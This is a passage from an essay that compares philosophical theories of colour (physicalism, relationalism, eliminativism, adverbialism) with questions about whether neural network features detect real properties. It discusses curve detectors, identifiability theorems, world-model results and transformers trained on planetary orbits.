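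The choice of background raises the same difficulty, because an object that looks brown against a light background looks orange against a dark one. Hardin asks which background shows the true colors of a set of Munsell chips, and says nobody in color technology would try to answer, because the right background depends on the task. Brill's commentary adds that metameric matches, in which surfaces with different reflectances look the same color, depend on the lamp. Sorting reflectances into types by whether they match therefore seems to require treating one lamp as the correct one.

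Byrne and Hilbert accept that they can't say exactly which reflectance types people's color experiences represent, but add that their critics can't say exactly which properties those experiences represent either. When people disagree about which chip is unique green, Byrne and Hilbert conclude that most of them are slightly wrong, and that perhaps nobody can find out who is right. They don't find this alarming, because small errors about exact properties are common. Between 3% and 5% of people have aniseikonia, a difference in image size between the two eyes that makes them misjudge whether a surface directly faces them, and nobody concludes from this that surfaces have no orientation.

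Hardin calls this "a damning admission" and compares it to saving the electromagnetic ether by declaring the earth's motion through it unknowable. Byrne and Hilbert reply that the ether theory, unlike color realism, made a prediction that failed. They compare their position to knowing that someone murdered Professor Plum without knowing who did it.

Jonathan Cohen, another commentator, objects that a murder investigation starts from background knowledge that the color case lacks. Byrne and Hilbert respond by describing a row of green chips that changes steadily from bluish at one end to yellowish at the other. If the steps are small enough, some chip in the row is probably neither bluish nor yellowish.

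The argument works if "bluish" refers to the same property for everyone. But if each person's crossing point is just a fact about how the chips affect that person, the row has many crossing points, none of which is the true one. Either way, everyone can agree about the two ends of the row.

Averill imagines people whose M cones are less sensitive between 540 and 600 nanometers and who therefore see gold jewelry as red. They would agree among themselves about which things are red, as we do, and Averill sees no principled reason to prefer our judgments. Byrne and Hilbert treat this as a remote skeptical possibility that nobody has to rule out to know that tomatoes are red. This standard reply to general skepticism is less satisfying here, because these people would differ from us only by a small change in one pigment, and humans already differ from one another in their pigments.

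### Whether anything physical has the right structure

Adam Pautz asks what physical property a certain degree of reddishness could be. One candidate is the set of all reflectances that are reddish to that degree. But one degree of reddishness can be twice another, and it makes no sense to call one set of reflectances twice another. Another candidate is a quantity computed from the light, such as the cone difference L − M. Such quantities have ratios and differences, but these don't match the ratios and differences between colors. Werner and Wooten found in 1979, for example, that judgments of yellowness do not rise linearly with the corresponding cone difference. Adding exponents would fix the mismatch, but Pautz argues that this only relabels the surfaces with different numbers and doesn't reveal a new property of them.

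Byrne and Hilbert answer that Pautz has confused properties with ways of representing them. They say that four degrees is twice two degrees on the Fahrenheit scale, although the first temperature isn't twice the second, and that nobody concludes from this that temperatures aren't properties.

The example is awkward for them. The same two temperatures in Celsius are about −15.6 and −16.7, so the "twice" came from the Fahrenheit scale, not the heat. If "60% red" is like that, the proportions of hue come from how the visual system encodes surfaces. Their original proposal compared hue magnitudes to length, whose ratios are the same in any unit, and a note in their article sets aside ordinary temperature scales because they lack a privileged zero. So Pautz's objection seems to survive the reply.

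Pautz also questions whether tracking can determine what an experience represents. If some people had cones like ours but processed the signals from them differently, their brain states could track exactly the same reflectances as ours. Yet according to the opponent-process theory of color vision, they would experience different colors. If different color experiences represent different colors, then two states can track the same thing but represent different things. Byrne and Hilbert had already conceded that they found no existing theory of how mental states get their content convincing, including the causal covariation theories that would suit physicalism best. But they argue that one can make a plausible case for physicalism without such a theory.

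Broackes (2003), in *Do opponent process theories help physicalism about color?*, asks why anyone would characterize a color by its tendency to produce an intermediate brain signal rather than by the final effect, which is either a perception or whatever in the brain underlies it. Byrne and Hilbert can reply, as they did to other critics, that the cone formulas are illustrations and that hue magnitudes do not require the opponent-process theory to be true. But anyone who tries to complete the account by replacing the illustrations with a definition still faces Broackes's question, because they have to choose a stage of processing to work back from, and different stages give different answers.

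Adam Reeves proposes a compromise, which he calls partial color physicalism. Brightness corresponds to the level of light, and the yellow–blue dimension corresponds to a physical variable too, the changing color of daylight. Reeves says no such variable is known for the red–green dimension. That dimension is useful because it is independent of the other two and so picks up variation among surfaces that they miss. If Reeves is right, two dimensions of a single sensory system track physical variables and the third doesn't, so whether color tracks the world depends on the dimension.

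### Colors as dispositions and relations

An older idea, often associated with John Locke, is that yellow is the disposition to look yellow to typical people in daylight. A lemon has this disposition even in the dark, just as salt is soluble even in the jar. Unlike a reflectance, though, this disposition is defined by how things look to people.

Mark Johnston's version starts from beliefs that seem central to the concept of color. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) sets out the five that he lists, using canary yellow as the example:

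- Some of the things we take to be canary yellow, such as canaries, really are.
- A thing's being canary yellow sometimes explains why it looks that way.
- Canary yellow has its own place in the pattern of similarities and differences between shades.
- Looking at a thing is enough to justify a belief that it is canary yellow.
- Looking at a canary yellow thing fully reveals what canary yellow is.

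Johnston argues that no property satisfies all five. He gives up the last, which he calls Revelation, and concludes that dispositions satisfy the rest well enough to be called colors. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that Revelation was ever an ordinary belief, since it sounds like something a philosopher would come up with. If so, dropping it is a small concession. The case against physicalism is also somewhat weaker, because reflectance physicalism conflicts with Revelation too, as people can't learn an object's reflectance curve just by looking at it.

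Byrne and Hilbert challenge dispositionalists to explain why an account of color should mention perceivers at all. They call this Berkeley's Challenge, and they point out that square things are disposed to look square, but nobody thinks that being square consists in looking square. Rulers, touch and shape's large role in physics all constrain claims about shape independently of how things look. Byrne and Hilbert acknowledge that color has no independent test of this kind, which suggests an answer to their challenge. Rosenqvist raises a different worry about dispositionalism: if blue is the power to cause blue experiences, the definition of "blue" contains the word "blue".

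Cohen and other relationalists go further and relativize colors to particular perceivers and circumstances. Grass is food for cows but not for people, so a farmer who calls it food and a cook who says it isn't can both be right. On this view, a chip can likewise be unique green for Smith in one situation and bluish green for Jones in another, and neither is mistaken. Relationalists can still be physicalists, as Jakab and McLaughlin are, if they hold that each relativized color is some physical property.

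Byrne and Hilbert object that relationalism makes color vision almost infallible and spoils simple explanations of behavior. Suppose a monkey eats a tasty crimson fruit, sees another one, and reaches for it because it has the same color. If the circumstances differ slightly, the first fruit looked crimson-for-the-monkey-in-circumstance-1 and the second looks crimson-for-the-monkey-in-circumstance-2. Those are different properties, so a relationalist can't explain the reach by saying that the fruits have the same color. A relationalist could answer that the fruits also share a broader property, such as being crimson for that monkey in most forest light. But the broader the range of circumstances, the more often the monkey can be wrong, and the closer relationalism comes to the view it was supposed to replace.

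### Doing without colors

Eliminativists hold that nothing is colored. Their main argument is that a tomato's reflectance, microscopic structure and effects on perceivers fully explain why it looks red, so there is no reason to believe in a further property of redness. Byrne and Hilbert point out that this argument is effective against people who think redness is something over and above those properties, but assumes what it needs to prove against anyone who thinks redness *is* a type of reflectance. Eliminativists must therefore also show that no physical property could be redness, which is why Hardin's and Pautz's objections matter so much.

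Hardin accepts the conclusion. Rosenqvist describes him as treating color as a useful illusion, so that seeing a blueberry as blue is as illusory as seeing lights when you press on your closed eyes. Unlike those lights, though, seeing blue gives you information about the fruit in front of you, which helps you find ripe blueberries.

Byrne and Hilbert find it mysterious that so many animals would have evolved to represent properties that nothing has. They also warn that the same reasoning would imply that the world contains no sounds, smells or tastes.

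Most eliminativists don't want people to stop using color words. Descartes suggested that when we say we perceive colors in objects, we should understand this to mean that we perceive something in them whose nature we don't know and which produces a vivid sensation in us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fictionalists such as Gatzia recommend treating many ordinary color sentences as if they were true, because the practice of using them is worth keeping. This fiction is useful to the perceivers themselves, unlike a feature label that is a fiction useful only to the researcher studying the model.

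### Color as a way of perceiving

Most of these positions assume that color is a property of something, and differ on what has it. Mazviita Chirimuuta's *Outside Color* (2015) rejects that assumption and defends *adverbialism*, the view that colors are ways of perceiving objects and are neither wholly in the objects nor wholly in the mind. Similarly, a limp is a way of walking, and it would be odd to ask whether it is in the leg or in the pavement. Rosenqvist notes the obvious objection that people say blueberries are blue, not that they perceive blueberries "blue-ly".

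Adverbialism changes what counts as a correct experience. A gray icon looks different against different backgrounds, partly because vision exaggerates the contrast at its edge. Someone who thinks color vision should show us an object's true color will call this an error. Some adverbialists and relationalists disagree, because the exaggeration makes the icon easier to see.

Their case is stronger if color vision does more than reveal colors. Akins and Hahn argued in 2014 that it helps animals see in general, because color differences let them pick out form, motion, depth and texture faster and more accurately than they could in black and white. Hilbert defends the opposing view that the function of color vision is to represent the stable reflectances of surfaces. The two functions are compatible in most scenes, but they conflict in cases like the icon, where exaggerating a difference makes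 the edge easier to find but the surface harder to measure.

### Sensors that serve the body

Philosophers who want a scientific account of the mind commonly assume that the senses report objective features of the world. Kathleen Akins (1996) disputes this in *Of sensory systems and the “aboutness” of mental states*. Some senses seem to be *narcissistic*, meaning that their signals depend on the organism's own interests.

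The main example is the sense of heat and cold. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold water for a minute, then put both in the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Your hands therefore don't reliably measure the water's temperature, but their signals do indicate which way your skin temperature is changing, which the body needs to know when it is in danger of burning or freezing. Akins concludes that we should study such a system by asking what it does rather than what it detects. Akins even suggests that the signals from many sensory systems may not be about anything, in any familiar sense.

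A defender of the traditional view can reply using Ruth Millikan's theory of representation. On this theory, a sensory system's main function is to trigger and guide behavior, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove, rather than to detect things. But the behavior succeeds only if the system's signals correspond in some regular way to outside conditions, and evolution could hardly have produced another simple and reliable way to guide it. So explaining what the system does requires describing the outside conditions it depends on.

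The reply shows that a signal can be useful and also track a condition. It doesn't show that the condition is as simple as temperature, and for the hands in the bowl it evidently isn't. The reply also gives a reason to be careful with the example. Skin receptors respond to the skin and what touches it, while vision and smell guide behavior towards things at a distance, so their signals may relate to the world differently.

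Recalibration causes a related problem. Muscle spindles, which respond to a muscle's length, change their sensitivity as the muscle stretches and contracts, so the same signal can correspond to different lengths. We can still call them detectors if the system that uses the signal also accounts for the current sensitivity. But then the detector is the spindle together with that system, and studying the spindle alone would give the wrong answer.

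### From colors to features

The philosophers in this debate wrote about color, so applying their views to neural networks requires inference. Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model that is highly active on contracts, wedding invitations and condolence letters, and barely active on text messages. Turning it up makes the model write "I regret to inform you" instead of "sorry". The researchers label it "formal", but no simple measurement of the text, such as sentence length or the number of contractions, matches its activity.

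| View of color | Counterpart for the "formal" feature | Nearest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | It detects a real but complicated type of text | Detector |
| Relationalism | It detects what is formal for this model in this context | Between detector and construction |
| Eliminativism | It represents texts as having a property that none of them has | Construction, with a false label |
| Adverbialism | It is a way in which the model processes text | Construction |
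| Akins's view | Its role in the model matters more than what activates it | Construction |

The physicalist option is too easy to satisfy if any set of texts counts as a property. Every direction in activation space, even one chosen at random, is more active on some texts than on others, so every feature would be a perfect detector of "whatever activates this feature". Byrne and Hilbert avoid the equivalent problem for color by refusing to define colors by a model that perfectly predicts how things look, because that definition would leave no room for illusion. A claim that a feature detects something likewise has to allow for the feature being wrong. The label "references to coffee" was specific enough to be false, since the feature also responded to coffins.

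Hardin's demand for a ruler is therefore reasonable for feature labels too, and many features can meet it more easily than colors can. Researchers can check for the word "coffee" without using the model, and they can look up the temperature in Boston. Formality is more like color, because the best available standard for it is probably agreement among human readers.

The relationalist option has a problem like the one with the monkey's fruit. If the feature represents formal-for-this-model-in-this-context, then two models that disagree about whether an invitation is formal can both be right. But a researcher needs a property that a contract and a condolence letter share to explain why the same direction has the same effect in both.

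Akins's question suits some features much better than the detector question does. For example, it is easy to say what the Llama neuron that promotes "John" does, but hard to say what it detects. Reeves's compromise shows that a system can contain dimensions of both kinds.

None of the color views matches the third reading, on which a proposed feature comes from the researcher's method. Even eliminativists agree that people see colors and that the underlying brain states are real. The closest parallel is in the experiments on unique hues, where the researchers' choice of samples changed which hues people picked. With features, the question of whether a proposed feature exists at all comes before any question about what it represents.

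### Where the comparison fails

Much of the color debate is about conscious appearance. Byrne and Hilbert ask what property a tomato appears to a person to have, which they separate from the content of early stages of visual processing. An early stage might represent edges and blobs without the person experiencing them. A model feature is more like one of those early stages than like a person's experience of a tomato.

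Several of the arguments don't apply to model features because they depend on how things appear to someone. Revelation concerns what a person learns from having an experience, and Hardin's argument about orange starts from how orange looks. Philosophers also discuss whether two people could use color words identically while one sees red where the other sees green. Asking the same question about two language models would first require a reason to think that anything appears to them at all. The objections about structure, error and the choice of a processing stage do apply, since none of them requires an experience.

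Networks are also easier to study than people, because researchers with access to a model can read and change its weights. If they have the training data, they can count how often "coff" came from "coffin" and train a new model on text with more funerals. Pautz had to imagine people with ordinary cones and different later processing. In a network, a researcher can freeze the early layers, retrain the later ones, and see whether a direction that tracks the same inputs now has a different role. Someone could also build a model with an altered input stage, which would correspond to Averill's people with altered M cones.

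Such experiments can show what a feature responds to and what it affects, but not which theory of content is correct. Two researchers with a complete record of the "formal" direction's causes and effects could still disagree about what it represents. One might say that it represents the texts that activate it, and the other that it represents whatever has to be true for its effects on the output to be appropriate. Byrne and Hilbert had the same problem with color. They had no theory of content that they found convincing, so they aimed only to make physicalism "a credible hypothesis".

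## The case that features detect properties of the world

On one family of theories, an internal state gets its content from its history. These theories suit the detector reading, because developers can record how a neural network got its weights.

### Horses, and cows at night

Suppose a neuron in an image classifier responds strongly to photos of horses and also to photos of cows at night. Most people would say it detects horses and sometimes misfires. But if a neuron represents whatever it correlates with, this one represents "horse or cow at night", and its responses to cows are not errors. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem and usually credit the example to Jerry Fodor.

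Millikan and other supporters of *teleosemantics* try to explain misrepresentation with the idea of a function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A heart that stops pumping has therefore malfunctioned, but one that pumps well without making a sound is fine. In the same way, if a neuron in a classifier has its current weights because responding to horses improved the classifier's answers, its function is to respond to horses, and its response to a cow is a malfunction.

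In a network, researchers can calculate the selection pressure. Suppose the neuron's output a adds directly to the classifier's score for "horse", which the classifier converts into a probability p. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the derivative of the loss with respect to a is

∂Loss/∂a = p − y

where y is 1 if the photo's label is "horse" and 0 if it isn't. On a horse photo with p = 0.8, the derivative is −0.2, so training pushes the neuron's output up. On a cow at night with p = 0.8, it is 0.8, so training pushes the output down, four times as hard. But if the data contain a thousand horses for every such cow, and the network can't yet tell them apart, the total push is about 200 up and 0.8 down. The neuron will keep responding to cows.

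This defines "misfire" in a way that doesn't depend on how anyone labels the neuron. The response to the cow raised the loss, and it remained only because it came with a response to horses that lowered the loss by much more.

What the neuron was selected to detect depends on the training data. If the people who labeled the photos also mistook cows at night for horses, then y is 1 for those cows too, and training selected the neuron to detect both horses and cows at night. If the data contained no cows at night, the neuron's response to them never affected training. The training history then fits "horse" and "horse or cow at night" equally well, because both descriptions pick out the same photos in the data.

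How the network uses the neuron can help determine what it represents in that last case. Suppose a later layer uses it to predict how the animal would look in daylight. If the layer confidently predicts a mane and no horns, that prediction is false of the cow, so the neuron's firing can count as an error. If the layer predicts horns half the time, "horse or cow at night" may be the better description.

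A harder problem is that training doesn't select neurons one at a time. One neuron might respond to horses, cows at night and submarines, while two others cancel out its responses to the cows and submarines. Its response to a submarine then doesn't hurt the model's performance, so it isn't a malfunction. The whole group of neurons is the detector, just as the muscle spindle and the system that reads it were the detector together.

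Removing part of a network doesn't always reveal what that part represents. Williams and colleagues cite an argument by Harding (2023) about a method that repeatedly fits a linear probe for some property and deletes the direction it finds. If the model's behavior changes, the cause may be the loss of that property or of another property that the same directions encode. For example, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" would share almost all of their directions.

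A language model is trained to predict the next token, so training selects features that help with prediction, whether or not they match the world. Suppose a farmer in a story mistakes a cow for a horse and goes to fetch a saddle. An active horse feature helps the model predict "saddle", so the feature is working correctly even though the story contains no horse. Such features will track the world only as far as the world shapes the text, and writers' mistakes shape the text too.

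### Curve detectors

The classic example of a well-supported detector is a family of neurons that respond to curves. Olah and colleagues described them in 2020 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation.

Some of their evidence came from the inputs. When they adjusted an image to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, a curve appeared. The photos that excited it most contained curves at the expected orientation, as did the artificial drawings that excited it. When they rotated a photo, the neuron's response weakened and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond more strongly.

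Other evidence came from the network itself. The weights into a curve neuron showed how it combines simpler neurons that detect short edges along the curve. Later neurons use its output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. The researchers also set the weights of a small circuit by hand, following their explanation, and the circuit responded much as the original neurons did.

These tests are stronger together because they would fail for different reasons. For example, the photos that most activate a car wheel neuron would contain plenty of curves, but the neuron would probably respond weakly to a bare arc on a plain background. Still, Olah and colleagues could not rule out that the curve detectors occasionally respond to something else.

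Curves are also an unusually easy case because they are visible in the image, and a researcher can draw one to order and measure its radius without using the network. Curves therefore have the kind of independent measure that Hardin wanted for hue.

Many neurons are less clear than this. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scored each neuron by how similar the five images that activated it most were to each other. In an early layer of ResNet50, another image classifier, the paper grouped similar activations into 256 clusters and took a direction from each. On average, these directions scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons. This suggests looking for detectors among directions as well as neurons, but the score only covers the images that activate a unit most. The horse neuron would score very well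 if its top five images all showed horses, no matter how it responded to cows. The paper partly addressed this by testing whether an automated judge could predict responses to less extreme images. Both kinds of unit were harder to predict on these images, but the directions remained more predictable than the neurons.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

Feature labels often name properties that are not in the input the way a curve is in an image, such as the season in which someone wrote a text. The usual argument that models detect such properties is that a system that predicts well in new situations probably has internal states that carry information about whatever produces the data, since it would otherwise need a lot of luck.

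Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this for agents, systems that choose actions to reach goals. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent observes the full state of the environment. Given the same history and the same goal, it always chooses the same action.
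- For any goal that combines sequences of up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. For example, suppose a robot has a faulty button that opens a door on 30% of presses. The robot succeeds if it goes left and the door then opens at most k times in 100 presses, or if it goes right and the door then opens more than k times. If k is 20, a competent robot goes right, because the door will very likely open more than 20 times. If k is 40, it goes left. It switches at around k = 30, so an observer can infer the probability from its choices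 even though the robot never reports it.

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is 0.068 when n = 101 and 0.022 when n = 1,001. The bound is much less informative about rare events, so a capable agent may know very little about them. For P = 0.001 and n = 101, it is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself.

The theorem requires competence at every goal in the set, which real agents rarely have. Richens and colleagues tested a weaker condition in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which makes the bound useless, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents could handle.

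Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose at random between actions, provided δ is below 1/2, and to environments that the agent observes only in part. Cifuentes also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

Planning ahead matters. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for every goal that its next step decides, whatever the true probabilities are, so its choices can't reveal those probabilities.

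A language model that only outputs next-token probabilities already contains a transition model in a trivial sense, because it explicitly gives the chance that each token follows a text. The theorem doesn't address how much the language model represents about the world behind the text, which remains uncertain.

Even for agents, the theorem supports the detector reading less than it first appears to. It recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices and places no condition on the agent's activations. A table that listed a good action for every history and goal would satisfy it without having any features. Richens and colleagues also say their result doesn't show that an agent uses the model for planning or anything else. The original theorem takes the list of states as given, whereas interpretability researchers usually have to find out which states a network distinguishes.

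### Recovering hidden causes up to a linear map

Identifiability theory, which studies when data determine the hidden variables that produced them, says more about activations. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, considered classifiers. In their setup, each image comes from a list of latent variables q, which is a point on a sphere. The points for each class cluster around a center, the centers are numerous and well spread out, and two different points never produce the same image. A classifier that reaches the lowest possible loss then has an activation h that is a linear transformation of the latent variables:

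h = Aq

The classifier receives only images and class labels, never q, but a linear probe can read every latent variable from its activations.

The matrix A is unknown, however. Suppose the latent variables are temperature T and rainfall R, on comparable scales, and the layer has two neurons:

h₁ = T + R

h₂ = T − R

A probe can read temperature T perfectly as (h₁ + h₂)/2, although neither neuron tracks temperature alone. It can just as perfectly read T + 3R, where R is rainfall, as 2h₁ − h₂, and the same is true of every other linear combination of the two. Whenever A is invertible, a perfect probe score shows that the layer has kept the information, but not that the model treats temperature as a unit. The same problem arose with L and M cones, whose signals anyone can recover from L + M and L − M.

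Language models have a similar result. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a next-token predictor's representation approximates a linear transformation of the log-probabilities of the hidden concepts, given the text. The approximation improves as the text comes closer to determining the concepts. So even in theory, a text model's activations would reflect how likely it is that a story takes place in winter, and would become a good guide to the season only where the text makes it clear. (*All or None* (2024) proves a different kind of linear relation, between two language models that make the same predictions, which doesn't by itself connect either model to the world.)

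Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, worked out how far one can go beyond a linear mixture. They found that the best possible classifier has activations of the form

h = Aq + ν(q)

where ν(q) is anything that the output layer ignores. That part can depend on the latent variables in any way at all, so a probe might find a clear pattern there that the classifier never uses. If the layer has fewer dimensions than the number of independent combinations of latent variables on which the labels depend, even the linear part of the result generally fails. In a simulation with eight such combinations, nonlinear networks beat linear ones whenever the layer had fewer than eight dimensions. With eight or more, both kinds were nearly perfect.

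Single neurons match single latent variables only under stronger conditions. In the theorem, the layer has exactly as many neurons as latent variables, outputs can't be negative, and training favors low activity while keeping output variance fixed. The latent variables are also non-negative and usually small.

A small calculation shows why these conditions help. Let q₁ and q₂ be independent, with exponential distributions of mean 1 and variance 1. Outputs can't be negative, which rules out a neuron that outputs q₁ − q₂. A neuron could output (q₁ + q₂)/√2, which has the right variance, but its average squared output would be 3, compared with 2 for a neuron that outputs q₁ alone. Pressure towards low activity therefore favors the unmixed neuron. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, every network in this setting recovered the latent variables almost perfectly up to a linear map, but individual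 neurons matched individual latent variables only in the networks with non-negative outputs and sparse latent variables like these.

A second argument applies to sparse autoencoders, which can find more features than a layer has dimensions. Suppose three latent variables share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 2) could come from the third variable alone or from the first two together. If at most one variable is active at a time, it must come from the third. Zhou and Klindt prove more generally that the activations uniquely determine the latent variables when those variables are sparse enough.

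All of these theorems assume that training reached the best possible loss and that there is a true list of latent variables. The programmer of a simulation writes that list, but nobody has one for ordinary text. T + R and T − R could generate the same data as T and R, with a slightly different rule for turning latent variables into text. Sparsity or independence can justify preferring one list over another, but only if the real causes are sparse or independent. The theorems are good evidence that successful networks preserve information about hidden causes, but much weaker evidence that any particular feature detects a particular cause.

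### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a useful test because physicists know the hidden causes exactly. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. The model received the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

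The researchers fine-tuned the model, training it a little further on small new tasks whose answers depend on the Newtonian state of the system: its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They did this instead of relying on probes, which can't show which of several readable descriptions of the hidden state a model uses. A model that already organizes orbits by their Newtonian state should generalize from a few examples based on that state. This model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

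They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions for our solar system were poor when it was trained on 1% of the true forces. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to find a law that fit its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

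Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such a model might instead learn to predict legal moves without distinguishing boards that allow the same ones. Most of the top predictions from models trained on lists of moves were legal. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Training on moves also didn't make the transformer treat different move sequences that led to the same board more alike on new tasks. It scored 0.70 on a measure of this, compared with 0.71 for a transformer without that training.

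The orbit result has a similar explanation, since someone who knows the ellipse can predict the next position without calculating a force. The force test was also somewhat unfair. A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer, which saw only positions, had little evidence about the mass that Newton's formula requires, while the comparison model received the masses directly. This may account for some of the errors in the size of the force across many solar systems. It doesn't explain the poor results on our own solar system, where the force always points towards the sun and the transformer had examples of its size.

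More generally, good predictions may not reveal a law because different laws can fit the same data. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. With suitable units, an object one unit from the center and moving sideways at speed 1 follows the same circle under both forces, so no amount of data about that circle can distinguish them. But an object released from rest two units from the center accelerates at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring-like force.

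This is another form of the problem of the cow at night, and the remedy is again to change the conditions. But it can't fully explain the transformer's failure. Vafa and colleagues' data included elongated orbits, which could have ruled out the wrong law, because a spring-like force would put the sun at the center of the ellipse instead of at a focus.

### Replies that change the training

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the transformer failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighboring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the coordinates from the trained model's token embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens, with an R²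 of only about 0.86. A circular orbit became four fuzzy clumps. Such inaccurate positions would make it hard for the model to calculate distances, which it needs to calculate the force.

They therefore trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding a little noise to the past positions so that the models learned to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. The table gives the approximate R² of the best linear probe in any layer:

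| Positions visible | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The first row makes sense in light of how one predicts motion from two positions. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration, then for a short time step Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The rest of the prediction is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model given only two positions almost has to compute something close to this acceleration, while a model given 100 can instead work out the ellipse and continue it.

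Liu and colleagues' success depends on a simplification. Every sun in their data had the same mass, so a planet's position was enough to determine its acceleration. If the suns had different masses, the two positions in the shorter view would not be enough to determine how strongly a planet was being pulled.

Their experiment still supports the detector reading, because the length and orientation of an ellipse are real properties of an orbit. The model that saw 100 positions tracked the world as closely as the one that saw two, and it predicted future positions more accurately, though it didn't track the quantity that Vafa and colleagues had tested for. The results also show how easily a probe could mislead someone, since an R² of 0.9 for force would look like a discovery to anyone who didn't know that the same model encodes the ellipse at 0.998. Because all of this evidence comes from probes,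 it doesn't establish that either model uses the quantity it encodes.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data. This is the most important untested claim, because the two models should differ more in how they respond when something changes than in how well they fit familiar orbits.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, did test some changed conditions. They kept the division into bins but gave one transformer each planet's position relative to its star, and added a training loss that encouraged its activations for each planet to change predictably over time. They then fine-tuned it on 25 examples of the force per orbit. They measured direction with the cosine of the angle between predicted and true forces, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle:

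| Test | Ordinary transformer | Changed training |
|---|---|---|
| Original orbits | 0.337 | 0.544 |
| More elongated orbits | 0.308 | 0.508 |
| Star with twice the mass | 0.271 | 0.413 |

The improvement persisted under both changes without further training. But a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, which is far from Newton's law. These results also come from a single pretraining run of each model.

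Christou and colleagues also trained a transformer to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The model didn't use these outputs when it generated orbits, but its squared position error, averaged over five runs, fell from 0.86 to 0.14, and it fell in every run. (The unit is the square of the distance from the earth to the sun.) This suggests that representing a real physical quantity helps prediction, though a control experiment makes the evidence less clear. Transformers trained to output a quantity that isn't constant had a much larger average error, 2.02, but the angular momentum models had a lower error than these in only three of the five runs. The averages evidently depend heavily on a few bad runs.

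A model's predictions of orbits can also improve while its generated orbits conserve angular momentum, one of the basic regularities of real orbits, less well. In the original three runs, adding the loss for predictable change to the model with relative positions cut its position error from 0.20 to 0.14 but increased the drift in angular momentum from 0.45 to 0.73 on the researchers' scale.

Researchers can get closer to the true laws by building more physics into a model. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) reports that unconstrained models could not infer the true dynamics from trajectories alone and often failed when the researchers changed physical parameters. When the model's structure included rules for energy and friction, the remaining relationships became identifiable, and the model handled such changes much better. An internal quantity in such a model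 may closely match a physical one, but the match is partly due to the structure the researchers supplied, so it is weak evidence about what a language model would learn from text without that help.

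## The case that features are useful constructions

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on orbits, and the number of past positions the models could see determined whether they encoded the force or the ellipse more accurately. This is what we would expect if features are constructions, because on that view a system's inputs and tasks determine which distinctions it draws.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

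Biologists use the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular kind of organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, but they don't see red. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to neural networks and proposes that a system's representations depend on the constraints under which it develops. These constraints include an animal's senses, surroundings, goals and energy supply, and a network's architecture, training data and training objective.

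A network that identifies dog breeds and one that finds tumors will pick out different things in an image, and Bosch and colleagues argue that neither is objectively the better model of the world. They judge a representation by whether it captures the differences that matter for the system's goals. A hunting tiger needs to represent where its prey is and how to attack it, but doesn't need to simulate every particle.

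The hypothesis predicts that systems will share representations where they face similar demands. For example, vision, touch and echolocation can all detect a solid obstacle, so very different animals might represent obstacles in similar ways. The hypothesis also predicts that many of the remaining differences will be adaptations rather than errors.

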